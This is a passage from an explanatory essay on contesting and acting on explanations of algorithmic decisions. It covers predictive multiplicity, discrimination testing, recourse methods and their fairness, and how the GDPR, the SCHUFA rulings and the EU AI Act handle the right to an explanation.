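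An explanation can help someone find the right fact to submit. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital whose model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue. According to a counterfactual explanation, the model would not have predicted this if he ate meat. Linking a vegan diet to fatigue is sensible in general, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the link probably doesn't hold for him. Since the explanation shows that the prediction depends on his diet, he can submit his diagnosis as evidence against it. However, he has to know a good deal of medicine to see the connection.

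### When equally good models disagree

Even if the applicant's record is accurate and she has nothing to add, another model might have approved her. Developers make many choices that the data don't determine, such as the type of model or the random numbers that start its training. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about one person, which is called predictive multiplicity. For example, if the bank trained 100 such models, 35 might approve her and 65 might refuse her.

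Given her features, either approval or refusal is epistemically correct. If approval is correct, 65 models are wrong about her. If refusal is correct, 35 are. At least 35 of the 100 are therefore wrong, whichever it is, and Freiesleben and colleagues turn this into a general bound:

P(a randomly drawn model is wrong about her) ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse)

The bound assumes that her features are recorded correctly, that the bank's model is a random draw from the same process as the others, and that there is no good reason to think it better than them. It also requires the shares across all the models the process could produce. A sample of 100 models gives only an estimate, which tends to be slightly too low.

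The 35 per cent is a lower bound on the chance that a model drawn at random gets her case wrong, before anyone knows what that model decided. It is not the chance that her refusal was wrong. Once the bank has refused her, the decision is wrong only if approval was the correct answer, and the bound doesn't measure how likely that is. If refusal was correct, the bank's model is one of the 65 that got it right. The bound also misses any error that all the models share. If the old records make career changers look worse than they are, all 100 models might wrongly refuse one, and the bound would be zero.

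Freiesleben and colleagues count multiplicity among the kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. A 35-to-65 split among the models seems a better reason to review a decision than to reverse it. Most of the models agree with the bank, but the disagreement shows that the refusal depended partly on choices unrelated to the applicant. A reviewer could then look for evidence that none of the models had.

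Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, call the smaller share the conflict ratio. It is 0.35 in this case and cannot exceed 0.5. They tested ways to find the models, first on artificial data in which the two outcomes were thoroughly mixed for half of the cases, so equally good models should split about evenly on those cases. When the researchers trained 10,000 decision trees on the same 8,000 examples, changing only the settings and the random seed, the trees agreed too often. Training 200 trees, each on a random resample of the examples, came much closer to the true split. So a bank that reuses the same data for every model will report too little conflict, even if it is trying to be honest.

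The bank also has to decide which models count as equally good. Frohnapfel and colleagues accepted any model within 10 percentage points of the best one's accuracy. In their test on American employment data, the best model was right 77.6 per cent of the time, so a model that was right only 67.6 per cent of the time would count as equally good. If an applicant cited such a model against the bank, the bank could reply that its own model is better.

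### Reasons that should not have counted

Some explanations are enough by themselves to show that a decision was wrong. Suppose an employer's model rejected a candidate but would have selected him for an interview if he had been white and nothing else had changed. The German applicant's counterfactual wasn't enough because she had to show which of two answers was right, but this candidate only has to show that the answers differ. Huang and Grote argue that he can rely on this counterfactual even if it isn't the smallest change that would have helped him. One more year of experience might also have got him the interview, but that doesn't excuse the employer.

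Their main example is the case of Kyle Behm, an American engineering student with bipolar disorder. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Are workplace personality tests fair?*, Behm applied online in 2012 for hourly jobs at seven companies, including the supermarket chain Kroger. He had done similar work before, but all seven turned him down. A Kroger employee told him he had scored "red" on a personality test, which suggested he might ignore customers when upset. Most of the companies denied wrongdoing but suggested they could find him a job if he took no legal action. Behm and his father instead filed charges with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination.

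Behm has a case on this ground only if he would have got an interview with a better test score. He must also show that his disorder caused the low score, because employers may lawfully consider many aspects of personality. Finally, he must show that the disorder doesn't make him worse at the job. He could offer his record in earlier jobs as evidence of this, but another candidate given the same explanation might have no such record. Behm was also lucky to learn his score at all, since the companies that sell and use these tests disclose little about them.

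The evidence was more complete in an age discrimination case against an online tutoring company. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc*, a woman over 55 applied with her real date of birth and was automatically rejected. She applied again with a later date of birth and got an interview. HR Dive reports that the two applications were about a day apart and otherwise identical. The company denied the allegations, but in 2023 it agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a claim on behalf of more than 200 applicants. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a law firm's review, the EEOC's complaint described very simple software that asked for a date of birth and rejected people above a set age. But the woman's method would work equally well on an opaque model, and it didn't require the company to explain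 its decision.

Changing one forbidden characteristic to see whether the outcome changes can miss discrimination. Huang and Grote point out that a model might reject a candidate who would have succeeded as a white man, even though changing only the candidate's race or only their sex would have made no difference. Three characteristics give seven combinations to test, and ten give 1,023. A model may also rely on a postcode that is closely related to race, in which case changing the race on the form has no effect. An unchanged outcome is therefore only weak evidence against discrimination, though a changed outcome is strong evidence of it.

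### Who chooses the explanation

Many counterfactuals are true of the same decision, and usually the decision-maker chooses which to disclose. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan describe the consequences in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019). A method that looks for the easiest change will tend to pass over race, because nobody can change it, and so may conceal that the decision depended on race. Worse, the applicant may believe that the outcome was within their control. The decision-maker can also choose out of self-interest. A lender might explain how to qualify for the interest rate that earns it the most, without mentioning that the applicant could have qualified for a cheaper loan.

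None of this requires a false statement. Huang and Grote use the term "explanation hacking" for picking out the true counterfactuals that suit the decision-maker. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue more broadly that no single post hoc explanation of an opaque model is uniquely correct, so a company has enough freedom to produce ones that nobody can contest, even without deliberately tuning them. Making companies disclose the main reason for each decision would not be enough, because race might be a minor factor in a refusal and still be the one that changed the outcome.

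To correct a decision, a person needs evidence about that decision, not just about how the model behaves in similar cases. They must also be able to get this evidence without the decision-maker selecting it, because the decision-maker can leave out whatever shows the decision was wrong.

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026), which collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions, gives some support for the second requirement. In the disputes that had ended, people with access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, and people without it succeeded in 1 of 11. Four of those without access had received detailed explanations, and all four lost. Among those with access, the quality of the explanation made no visible difference.

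As Stewart says, these figures can't show that access causes success. Lawyers take on cases they can prove, and people with strong cases are more likely to obtain the evidence. Stewart also coded every case alone, and in borderline ones counted people as having access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, so the measure of access partly reflects how strong the case already was. The four losses are too few to support a firm conclusion, but they show that someone can have a good explanation and still fail.

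### Letting people question the model

Huang and Grote propose letting people choose the counterfactuals themselves. A person could submit a limited number of altered versions of their own case to the model and see whether the decision changes. Behm could have tested a higher personality score, and then a different race. Freiesleben and colleagues also recommend this kind of limited access, mainly so that people can find out whether an incorrect record affected the decision.

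A query is evidence of a past error only if the decision-maker should have used the altered value, or if the alteration should have made no difference. The bank's model would approve the refused applicant if her income were 50, but she earned 40, so this is not evidence that the refusal was wrong. The model would also approve her with a debt of 6, and if she does owe 6, the refusal should be overturned.

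Stewart works out the proposal in most detail. A person would have 30 days to ask for access and could then make up to 50 queries, which the company would have to run on the same version of the model that made the decision. About 10 to 15 queries would cover the standard protected characteristics, and the person could use the rest to test their own suspicions. They would have grounds for an appeal if a change that ought not to matter reversed the outcome or moved them by more than 15 percentile points. Near the threshold, 5 points would be enough. In Stewart's example, hiring software gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference, but it would not automatically lose, since people can disagree about whether two versions of an application are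 equivalent.

The limit on queries protects companies and their data, because with enough queries somebody could reconstruct the model or infer private information about the people whose records trained it. Barocas and colleagues expect firms to resist any scheme that threatens to reveal their models. Stewart thinks 50 queries are too few to reveal a model. That may be true of a large model, but it is certainly not true of a small one. If the invented bank returned scores, an applicant who knew her own score could recover all four numbers in the bank's formula with three more queries, changing one input at a time.

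A limit also makes it important to ask the right questions, and people may not know which those are. Behm knew that he had bipolar disorder but might not have realised that it could affect a test for a supermarket job. Huang and Grote therefore suggest giving people a case worker, much as a doctor asks a patient with headaches about things the patient would not have thought to mention. A case worker who had seen earlier disputes over the same model would know where it tends to go wrong. Contesting a decision with a case worker would cost much more than sending out an automatic explanation, and Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is reasonable.

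The decision-maker would also still be running the model, so a dishonest company could recognise the test queries and answer them with a fairer model than the one it uses for real applicants. Some carmakers used software to cheat on emissions tests in a similar way. Stewart proposes that regulators make unannounced checks with queries the company doesn't expect, and punish any difference between its test answers and its real decisions.

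## Actionability: knowing what to do next

An applicant who accepts that the bank was right to refuse her a loan still needs to know what would get her one. An explanation is actionable for a particular person if it tells them what they can do next, so the same explanation can be useful to some readers but not others.

Suppose a model predicts that a 58-year-old smoker has a high risk of heart disease, and an insurer refuses him cover because of it. His doctor wants to know which contributing factors are treatable, such as blood pressure. The model's developer wants to know whether the prediction depends on something irrelevant, such as which clinic took the measurements. The man wants to know whether the insurer would accept him if he gave up smoking, and how long he would have to wait. An explanation that attributes most of the risk to his age could be faithful to the model and still not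 help any of them decide what to do.

Most research on actionability concerns recourse, the ability of people in this man's position to get a better decision in future by changing something.

### From the closest input to a possible act

In its simplest form, Wachter and colleagues' counterfactual is the input x′ closest to the actual person x that gets a different output:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

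This formula allows an x′ in which the person is three years younger. Wachter and colleagues recognised that a counterfactual might involve only facts the person can't change, and suggested giving people several different counterfactuals.

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, put the restriction into the search itself:

minimise cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = approve and a ∈ A(x)

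The goal is now to find an action a, a list of changes to the inputs, from the set A(x) of actions available to a person with features x. No action in A(x) can change the person's age. An action can add a doctorate but not remove one, and it must keep the number of credit cards a whole number. The difficulty assigned to a change can depend on how far it moves the person among other applicants, since going from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income is usually harder than going from the 50th to the 55th.

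If the search finds nothing, that proves the person has no recourse, meaning that no permitted change would get them the loan. The proof works for linear models, but for other models Ustun and colleagues could only search an approximation, which can miss a change that exists. A bank can run this check on its past applicants before it uses a model. In a test on the records of 30,000 credit-card customers, several models had similar error rates, but some gave everybody recourse and others did not. The obstacle was an input that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted. Ustun and colleagues point out that a developer could replace it with one that records only recent defaults, so that old ones would stop counting.

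They also warn that somebody may follow the advice exactly and fail, because they unknowingly alter another input that the advice didn't mention.

### What else changes when a person acts

The invented bank's refused applicant earns 40, owes 15 and has been in her job for 1 year, which gives her a score of −0.8. (Money is in thousands of euros, and she needs a score of 0.) Her nearest counterfactual is an income of 50. She could try to get a raise, but suppose the only way to earn 50 is to change jobs. That resets her years in the job to 0:

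−3 + 0.08 × 50 − 0.10 × 15 + 0.5 × 0 = −0.5

The bank refuses her again. The counterfactual was correct about the formula, but it applied to someone who earns 50 and still has a year in her current job.

| What the applicant does | Income | Debt | Years in the job | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 15 | 1 | −0.8 |
| Gets a raise of 10 in the same job | 50 | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Changes jobs and reapplies at once | 50 | 15 | 0 | −0.5 |
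| Changes jobs and reapplies after a year | 50 | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Pays off 8 of debt from savings | 40 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Stays a year and pays off 4 of debt | 40 | 11 | 2 | 0.1 |

Paying off debt from savings is safer advice because it doesn't affect her income or job, and the bank's formula ignores savings. But she can only do this if she has 8 to spare. If she doesn't, staying in her job another year and paying off half as much would also work, because the extra year is worth 0.5. A search that changes as few inputs as possible would not return this combination.

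Job tenure had the largest of her three attributions, but it is also the input she has the least power to change quickly. She could wait until her one year in the job becomes three and she qualifies, but she needs the money this spring.

Karimi and colleagues proposed a general answer in *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020), which is to search over interventions in the world instead of altered inputs. This requires a structural causal model, a set of equations that states how each quantity depends on its causes. To work out the effect of an act, the computer fixes whatever the act changes directly and recalculates everything that depends on it. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, write the resulting search as

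minimise cost(x, a) subject to P(model approves | x, do(a)) ≥ t

where do(a) means that the person carries out act a, and t is the chance of success that the advice should offer. In the loan example, do(take the new job) sets income to 50 and years in the job to 0, so the search would reject a job change followed by an immediate application.

The difficulty is getting the causal model. A bank knows that a new job resets job tenure, but it is unlikely to know how a second job affects a person's spending or health. König and colleagues describe a version that needs only a diagram of what causes what, but it uses average effects instead of individual ones. Wachter and colleagues had made a more modest suggestion that would have been enough for a bank with three inputs, which was to calculate a change of income together with a change of career so that the counterfactual describes a realistic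 situation.

### Changing the score without changing the risk

A recommended change may be feasible and raise the score without making the person any more likely to repay. For a 28-year-old under one credit model, Ustun and colleagues' method listed changes that included an increase from 0 to 1 in the number of payments made 60 to 89 days late, even though paying late does not make someone a better borrower.

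*Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) describes a hypothetical university that scores applicants partly on how many books their family owns. An applicant could raise their score by buying 1,000 books, but would learn nothing from them without reading them. Decision-makers call this gaming, and the risk of it is a common objection to telling people how to get a better decision.

König and colleagues give the example of a company that screens candidates for software jobs. Candidates with a master's degree tend to be qualified, and so do self-taught programmers who are active on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The degree is a cause of being qualified, while GitHub activity is an effect. A rejected candidate could earn the degree or install a tool that posts meaningless changes every day. Installing the tool takes much less effort, so an ordinary search for the easiest change would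 recommend it. Karimi's method would too, since it considers only whether the model will accept the candidate.

König and colleagues therefore favour a third search, which replaces the model's approval with the real outcome:

minimise cost(x, a) subject to P(person is qualified | x, do(a)) ≥ t

This is a good reply to the objection about gaming, since advice of this kind makes people more likely to repay, which the bank wants. But it can be harder on applicants, because it rules out easy changes that would have worked. An applicant refused because of a crude proxy may also reasonably feel that she shouldn't have to do more than improve what the bank's formula measures.

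### Whether the promise holds

Recourse takes time, and the decision-maker may have changed the model by the time a person reapplies. The advice itself can cause this change. If thousands of candidates inflate their GitHub activity, it stops indicating skill. The next model trained on the records will give it no weight, and the candidates who followed the advice will be rejected again.

König and colleagues measured this in simulations, including one based on real data about college students' grades. They let rejected applicants follow the advice, retrained the model on data of which a third came from those applicants, and compared the old and new models' decisions about them. In the college example, the acceptance rate fell by nearly 80 per cent when the advice came from ordinary counterfactuals or Karimi's method, but did not fall when the advice aimed at real improvement. The difference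 is so large partly because they deliberately made the effect easier to change than the cause, so the first two methods always recommended changing the effect.

Even real improvement does not guarantee acceptance. In another of their examples, the rejected candidates have no degree and little capacity for independent work, which the company can't observe directly. A degree helps them, but when they all get one, graduates become less capable on average. If these candidates supply just 20 per cent of the new data, the retrained model rejects everyone with a degree, including those it would have accepted originally.

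Competition can make the advice fail even if the model doesn't change. Suppose a university has 40 places for 100 applicants and takes the 40 with the highest scores. If 30 of the rejected applicants raise their scores to the old cutoff, they are still behind nearly all of the original 40, and almost none of them gets in. Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, found this pattern in simulations on four real and two artificial data sets. Following advice to reach the old cutoff took effort and hardly improved people's chances over doing nothing. Higher targets worked better but took more effort, and they can't work for everyone. With 40 places, at most 40 of the 60 rejected applicants could succeed, and only by displacing everyone accepted before. Lending is less competitive because a bank can usually make more loans if more people qualify.

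An earlier simulation, *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023), likewise found that recourse stayed reliable over time only under a small set of conditions.

Advice can include a margin for error. In *Target-confidence Recourse Using tSeTlin machines*, Abeyrathna, El Mekkaoui and colleagues (2026) let the user choose how confident the model should be after the change, rather than just crossing the decision boundary. The refused applicant might aim for a score of 0.3, which would mean paying off 11 of debt instead of 8. They report that such advice survived small disturbances better than advice that stops at the boundary. But their data sets were small and covered artificial points, iris flowers and survival after breast-cancer surgery, so nobody had to act on the advice. Other researchers try to forecast how conditions will change. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* uses historical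 data to estimate trends, and *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) trains a system to give advice that should hold for a set period, even as other people act on the advice they receive.

All of these methods treat the future decision as something to predict, although the bank will make that decision itself. It could promise to lend to the applicant on the stated terms if her debt is 7 or less within the next 18 months and her income and job are unchanged. The bank would then carry the risk that its old model was wrong, which seems fair, since it gave the advice and she did the work. It would also have a reason to stop recommending changes that raise the score without lowering the risk of default. A university with 40 places could make such promises to only a few people, and it should tell the others that meeting the target may not be enough.

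An applicant needs three things from the bank's advice: she must be able to carry out the act, somebody must have worked out what else it will change, and the bank must honour the result. An explanation method can meet the first two needs if it has the right information, but only the bank can meet the third.

### Why recourse matters, and who does the steering

Huang and Grote describe two moral arguments for recourse. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020) base it on people's ability to plan their lives. A plan to buy a house may depend on getting a loan, which depends on clearing a debt first. Such planning is possible only if institutions behave in regular, understandable ways and people can correct what goes wrong. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022) start from capabilities, people's real options for living in ways they value. They argue that recourse matters because it gives people such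 options, so the options must be feasible and varied enough to suit different people's time and means.

The two arguments lead to slightly different requirements. If planning is what matters, the worst failure is for the bank to break its promise after the applicant has spent two years meeting its terms. If options matter, a letter with one reliable instruction is still inadequate for someone who can't follow it. For example, a parent caring for a child may be able to reduce a debt slowly but not work more hours.

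An institution that advises people also influences what they do. König and colleagues worry that model owners might direct applicants towards changes that suit the institution, such as becoming the kind of applicant for whom its predictions are more accurate. Even sincere advice can be paternalistic. For example, a bank that tells thousands of people to stay in their jobs is influencing their careers to reduce its own default rate.

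Withholding this information from applicants does not solve the problem, because the bank's formula rewards staying in a job whether or not they know it. Applicants who don't know can't weigh the loan against a better career. Offering several routes to approval leaves more of the choice to them. Decision-makers can also abuse their ability to withhold information. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) analyses systems that strategically withhold recourse and measures the extra burden this places on people. In its experiments, that burden often differed between social groups.

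### Who bears the cost

Recourse can be much harder for some people than for others. Ustun and colleagues trained one credit model on everybody and another without anyone under 35, a realistic gap because young adults often have no credit history. The median young adult refused by the first model had to move at least one input by 14 percentiles to be approved, compared with 66 percentiles under the second.

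The same advice can also be harder for some people to follow than for others. Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, compare telling one person to earn $500 more a month with telling another to keep a steady job for 24 months. Two years of steady work is much harder for someone who can only get precarious jobs. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) finds that ignoring what each individual can change may hide such differences. In its case study on partly synthetic loan data, accounting for individual constraints revealed that non-white women received recommendations that were less plausible and took more effort to follow.

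The usual measure of fairness compares the average cost of recourse among refused people in each group. Barrainkua and colleagues object that this ignores how many people are refused, and whether they should have been. They prefer to measure the social burden on a group:

burden = average cost for qualified people who were refused × share of qualified people refused

Suppose two groups each contain 100 people who would repay a loan. The bank wrongly refuses 5 of them in the first group and 20 in the second, and tells each person it refused to pay off 8 units of debt. The average cost per refused person is the same in both groups, but the average across all 100 people who would repay is 0.4 units in the first group and 1.6 in the second.

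This measure captures the most serious moral objection to recourse. Those 25 people were already good borrowers, and the bank is asking them to make up for its mistake. Huang and Grote add that offering recourse wrongly suggests it is up to the person to change, when the decision may have been at fault. Someone with grounds to challenge a refusal should do that first, but many of the 25 will never find out that they have grounds.

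Making predictions fairer doesn't reliably make recourse fairer. Barrainkua and colleagues tested a standard technique that equalises the share of qualified men and women a model accepts. On an income data set, the technique equalised the shares by accepting almost no qualified people of either sex, and the recourse burden on the worse-off sex rose. Their own method repeatedly retrains the model, giving more weight to qualified people for whom recourse would take a lot of effort. This lowered the burden without reducing accuracy, although the model still rejected about 45 per cent of the qualified people in the group it served worse.

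*Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (Cavus and Yardimci, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from 3,357 counterfactuals on five credit and income data sets. Two common ways of making predictions fairer slightly widened the average gap in recourse cost. A third, which adds or removes training examples near the decision boundary, did better on some measures. On the income data, however, it overcorrected, and the models accepted qualified women at 1.6 to 1.8 times the rate of qualified men. All the gaps in distance were small (about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1). The study also scored any gap in favour of the disadvantaged group as zero, so chance differences could raise the average but not cancel out.

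The gaps between groups were largest when the software that generates the advice looked for the most similar person the model had approved, and close to zero when it searched more freely. The first method presumably works badly for groups with few approved members, because the nearest approved person is less similar to the applicant. If so, some of the extra effort is unnecessary, because there is an easier route to approval that the software didn't find. A bank could fix that without changing its lending model.

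Some groups can be less likely than others to receive any advice. When Jabbari's system chose whom to advise on the income data, it advised 84 per cent of the eligible men and 67 per cent of the eligible women. It raised the acceptance rate by about 23 percentage points for rejected men and about 11 for rejected women. Jabbari had set the system to balance total cost against total success, without requiring it to treat the sexes equally.

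### Judging explanations by what they enable

Orgad and colleagues extend the demand for actionability from refused applicants to everyone who uses research on how models work. They argue that researchers should judge such work by whether it leads people to make concrete decisions they would not otherwise have made, to serve a goal beyond understanding the model. By this standard, a finding about a network's internals is actionable if it helps a developer remove a bias or a clinician decide when to override a prediction.

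The actionability of research can be graded on two scales, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action, from a vague hope that it "could inform safety research" to full instructions. Validation is how well the researchers have shown that the action helps. A counterfactual that tells an applicant exactly how much more to earn is very concrete, but it has no validation if nobody has checked what happens when people try.

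The tests for actionability depend on who is supposed to act. A developer's change to a model has to meet the same requirements as any other repair. For people who use a model's outputs, explanations must improve their decisions, be understandable to them, and be similar for similar cases. For regulators, an explanation should make some form of oversight feasible or cheaper, such as an audit that would otherwise be impractical.

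The field still falls well short of these standards. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, for 21.8 per cent of submissions, at least one reviewer called the work insufficiently actionable. Orgad and colleagues blame this partly on incentives, because researchers can publish a new method without showing that anybody can use it.

One objection is that nobody can tell in advance which discoveries will prove useful. The computer scientist David Bau made this case for curiosity-driven research in 2025. Orgad and colleagues largely agree, and say that exploratory work needs no immediate application. They cite a 2021 study that described certain layers of a language model as a kind of memory that stores and retrieves associations. The study contained no recommendations, but other researchers later used the idea to edit facts inside models. Orgad and colleagues want the field to track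 which insights eventually lead to practical uses.

That is a reasonable position for research funding, but it doesn't excuse a bank that sends a letter to a refused applicant, because she may change her life based on what the letter says. The standard also needs to be applied with care. An explanation may be worth having even if it changes nothing the reader does, as when a doctor reads one and rightly continues with the planned treatment. An explanation can also be highly actionable for the wrong party, such as a lender who learns from it which customers would accept a worse rate.

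Research on recourse still lacks validation with real people. The experiments described here changed records in a data set or simulated applicants who followed the software's recommendations. A bank could learn much more by giving some refused applicants its usual letter and others a plan suited to their circumstances. Two years later, it could compare how many people in each group had tried to follow the advice, what it had cost them, how many had got the loan, and how many were repaying it.

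## Which of these reasons the law adopts

European and American law can both require a bank that refuses a loan to give the applicant some explanation. No statute names the four reasons for wanting one, but each specifies who must explain what to whom, and those details suggest which reason the lawmakers cared about.

### The right to information about automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, prohibits decisions that a computer makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

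Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to know whether an organisation makes such decisions about them. If it does, it must give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and tell them what the processing could mean for them. The word "explanation" appears only in a recital, part of the law's non-binding preamble. Scholars therefore disagreed about whether people had a full right to an explanation (Górski, 2026, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*).

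Courts and their advisers disagreed as well. An appeals court in Amsterdam required companies to disclose only the weight a system gives each factor across all cases. An Advocate General, who advises the EU's highest court, thought people should also get the reasons for their own result. The difference matters because income might have half the weight in general, while one applicant was refused because of their credit history.

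### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled much of this in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by a specialist firm, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not giving the customer meaningful information about the logic involved. The court that had to enforce this ruling then asked the CJEU what Dun & Bradstreet had to do in practice.

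The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) states that the firm must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which personal data the firm used and how. The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement, so a firm that sent a plausible letter citing the wrong reasons would break the law.

Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is neither concise nor intelligible. Even the invented bank's formula would not be enough. An applicant who received its four numbers could calculate the score, but might not see that their short time in the job had counted against them.

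The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation, but it did not require this. It also held that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. A counterfactual doesn't serve that purpose very well, because it seldom proves a decision wrong unless it exposes a false record.

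The firm could not refuse to explain just by calling its method a trade secret. It must give the supposedly secret information to a court or supervisory authority, which then weighs the firm's interests against the customer's. The CJEU also ruled out national laws that deny access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The firm therefore no longer decides what is too secret to disclose, but the customer may have to start a legal dispute before a court or authority decides.

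### What SCHUFA has to explain

Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied these principles on 21 October 2026 in four cases against SCHUFA, the credit bureau. SCHUFA says it holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in Germany, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the national consumer federation vzbv. SCHUFA scores people by comparing their data with those of groups who had similar records in the past.

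Customers used to struggle to hold anyone to the GDPR. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026) describes how banks referred them to SCHUFA, which replied that it only supplied a probability and that the bank made the decision. In 2023 the CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. But customers who couldn't see how the bank made its decision had no obvious way to prove that it had drawn strongly on the score.

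*Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a letter that one of the four claimants received from SCHUFA in October 2023. The letter listed every score of his that SCHUFA had sent to its clients in the past year, with ratings for types of data such as past defaults and length of credit history. For enquiries from a single bank, the estimated chance that he would pay ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 per cent, and the letter did not explain why. He sued. A court in Chemnitz dismissed the part of his claim that sought an explanation, but an appeals court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to tell him how it weighted the most influential criteria and how informative his score was.

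The Federal Court of Justice set that order aside and sent all four cases back to Dresden. It agreed that calculating a score is an automated decision, but held that the right to an explanation also requires a significant effect on the person. A score has such an effect only if somebody else relied mainly on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The Dresden court had treated such reliance as irrelevant. The claimants must also reword two requests that the judges found too vague, one about the criteria that influence a score "most strongly" and one about how informative the score is.

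SCHUFA therefore won the appeals, but the court's reasons help its opponents. If SCHUFA sent a score to a company, and the company made an unfavourable decision at around the same time, courts must presume that the score was the main cause. SCHUFA can try to rebut this, but banks' legal duty to check creditworthiness themselves is not enough to do so. The judges relied on EU law's principle of effectiveness, under which people must be able to enforce their rights in practice. Six appeals courts had asked customers for more proof. Three weeks before the ruling, the title of Janal (2026), *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, had implied that German courts were following a "principle of ineffectiveness" instead.

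The judges also set out what SCHUFA must explain when the right applies. Listing the types of data with ratings from "++" to "––" is not enough. SCHUFA must give the criteria behind each rating, explain how it weighs the types of data against one another, and address obvious questions, such as why scores differ widely. It need not disclose a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation.

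The invented bank could meet this standard in one sentence: "Each year in your job counts as much as €6,250 of extra income or €5,000 less debt." This follows from the bank's weights, and most applicants could understand it. It would also let a competitor reconstruct most of the formula, so it does conflict with trade secrecy. LG Bayreuth (2025), a regional court, noted that German courts had treated such weights as trade secrets since 2014. According to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026), the Federal Court of Justice rejected SCHUFA's general claim that explaining its weights would reveal a protected algorithm. With a more complex model, the amount of income equivalent to a year in a job would vary between applicants, and the bank would have to state which applicants its explanation covers.

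The Bayreuth court had taken a different approach and ordered SCHUFA to state what the score would have been without each item of data. Complying with such an order requires someone to decide what "without" means. If the invented bank sets the missing input to zero, removing the applicant's debt raises her score from −0.8 to 0.7, while removing her income lowers it to −4.0. She might conclude that her income was not a problem, although a higher income would have got her the loan.

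### Two things SCHUFA does not have to explain

The Federal Court of Justice found no right under the GDPR to an explanation of how informative a score is, because evidence of a scoring model's scientific reliability is outside the scope of Article 15. A person can therefore find out how SCHUFA reached a score of 90 per cent, but has no right under that article to learn whether 90 per cent of people with that score pay. On this reading, the GDPR helps people contest a score but doesn't help them decide how far to believe it.

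It is also unclear whether SCHUFA must explain the "base score", which it says it calculates only for people's own information and does not send to companies. If that is true, the score has no significant effect on anybody, so SCHUFA doesn't have to explain it, even to the people it is meant to inform. The Dresden court must now establish the facts.

Hubrig mainly objects that the right arises only after the damage is done, when the loan has fallen through or somebody else has the flat. She thinks this reduces a means of controlling one's own data to a way of limiting harm. The objection is strongest for actionability, because a person who plans to apply for a mortgage next year would benefit most from an explanation now, but the court gives them no right to one. The judgments are much better suited to a person who wants to correct a past decision, since that person has already been refused.

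SCHUFA has begun replacing the disputed model with a score based on twelve criteria, which it advertises as more transparent, but consumers were already complaining about the new score's transparency in June. Since 20 November 2026, a new German provision on scoring has added another exception to the GDPR's ban on automated decisions. Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), a position paper by the German data protection authorities, explains that the provision lifts the ban but is not itself a legal basis for processing personal data. The provision shouldn't remove the right to an explanation either, because the Federal Court of Justice held that this right does not depend on whether the automated decision was lawful.

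### The AI Act's chain of duties

The GDPR's rules protect only people whose case a computer effectively decided. The EU's AI Act also covers systems that advise a human decision-maker, and it divides the work of explaining among several parties. If a software firm sells an employer a system for ranking job applicants, the Act calls the firm the provider and the employer the deployer. The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes hiring and credit scoring.

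*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) sets out the Act's duties. Under Article 11, the provider must document the system's design, logic and performance, which lets an authority look for faults in the model. Under Article 13, the provider must give the employer instructions on what the system can and cannot do and how to interpret its output. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it.

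The law adopts calibrated belief as a goal most clearly in Article 14. The people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and override it. Fortunately, the article does not assume that an explanation will achieve all this. In most experiments, explanations have done little to help people reject wrong advice.

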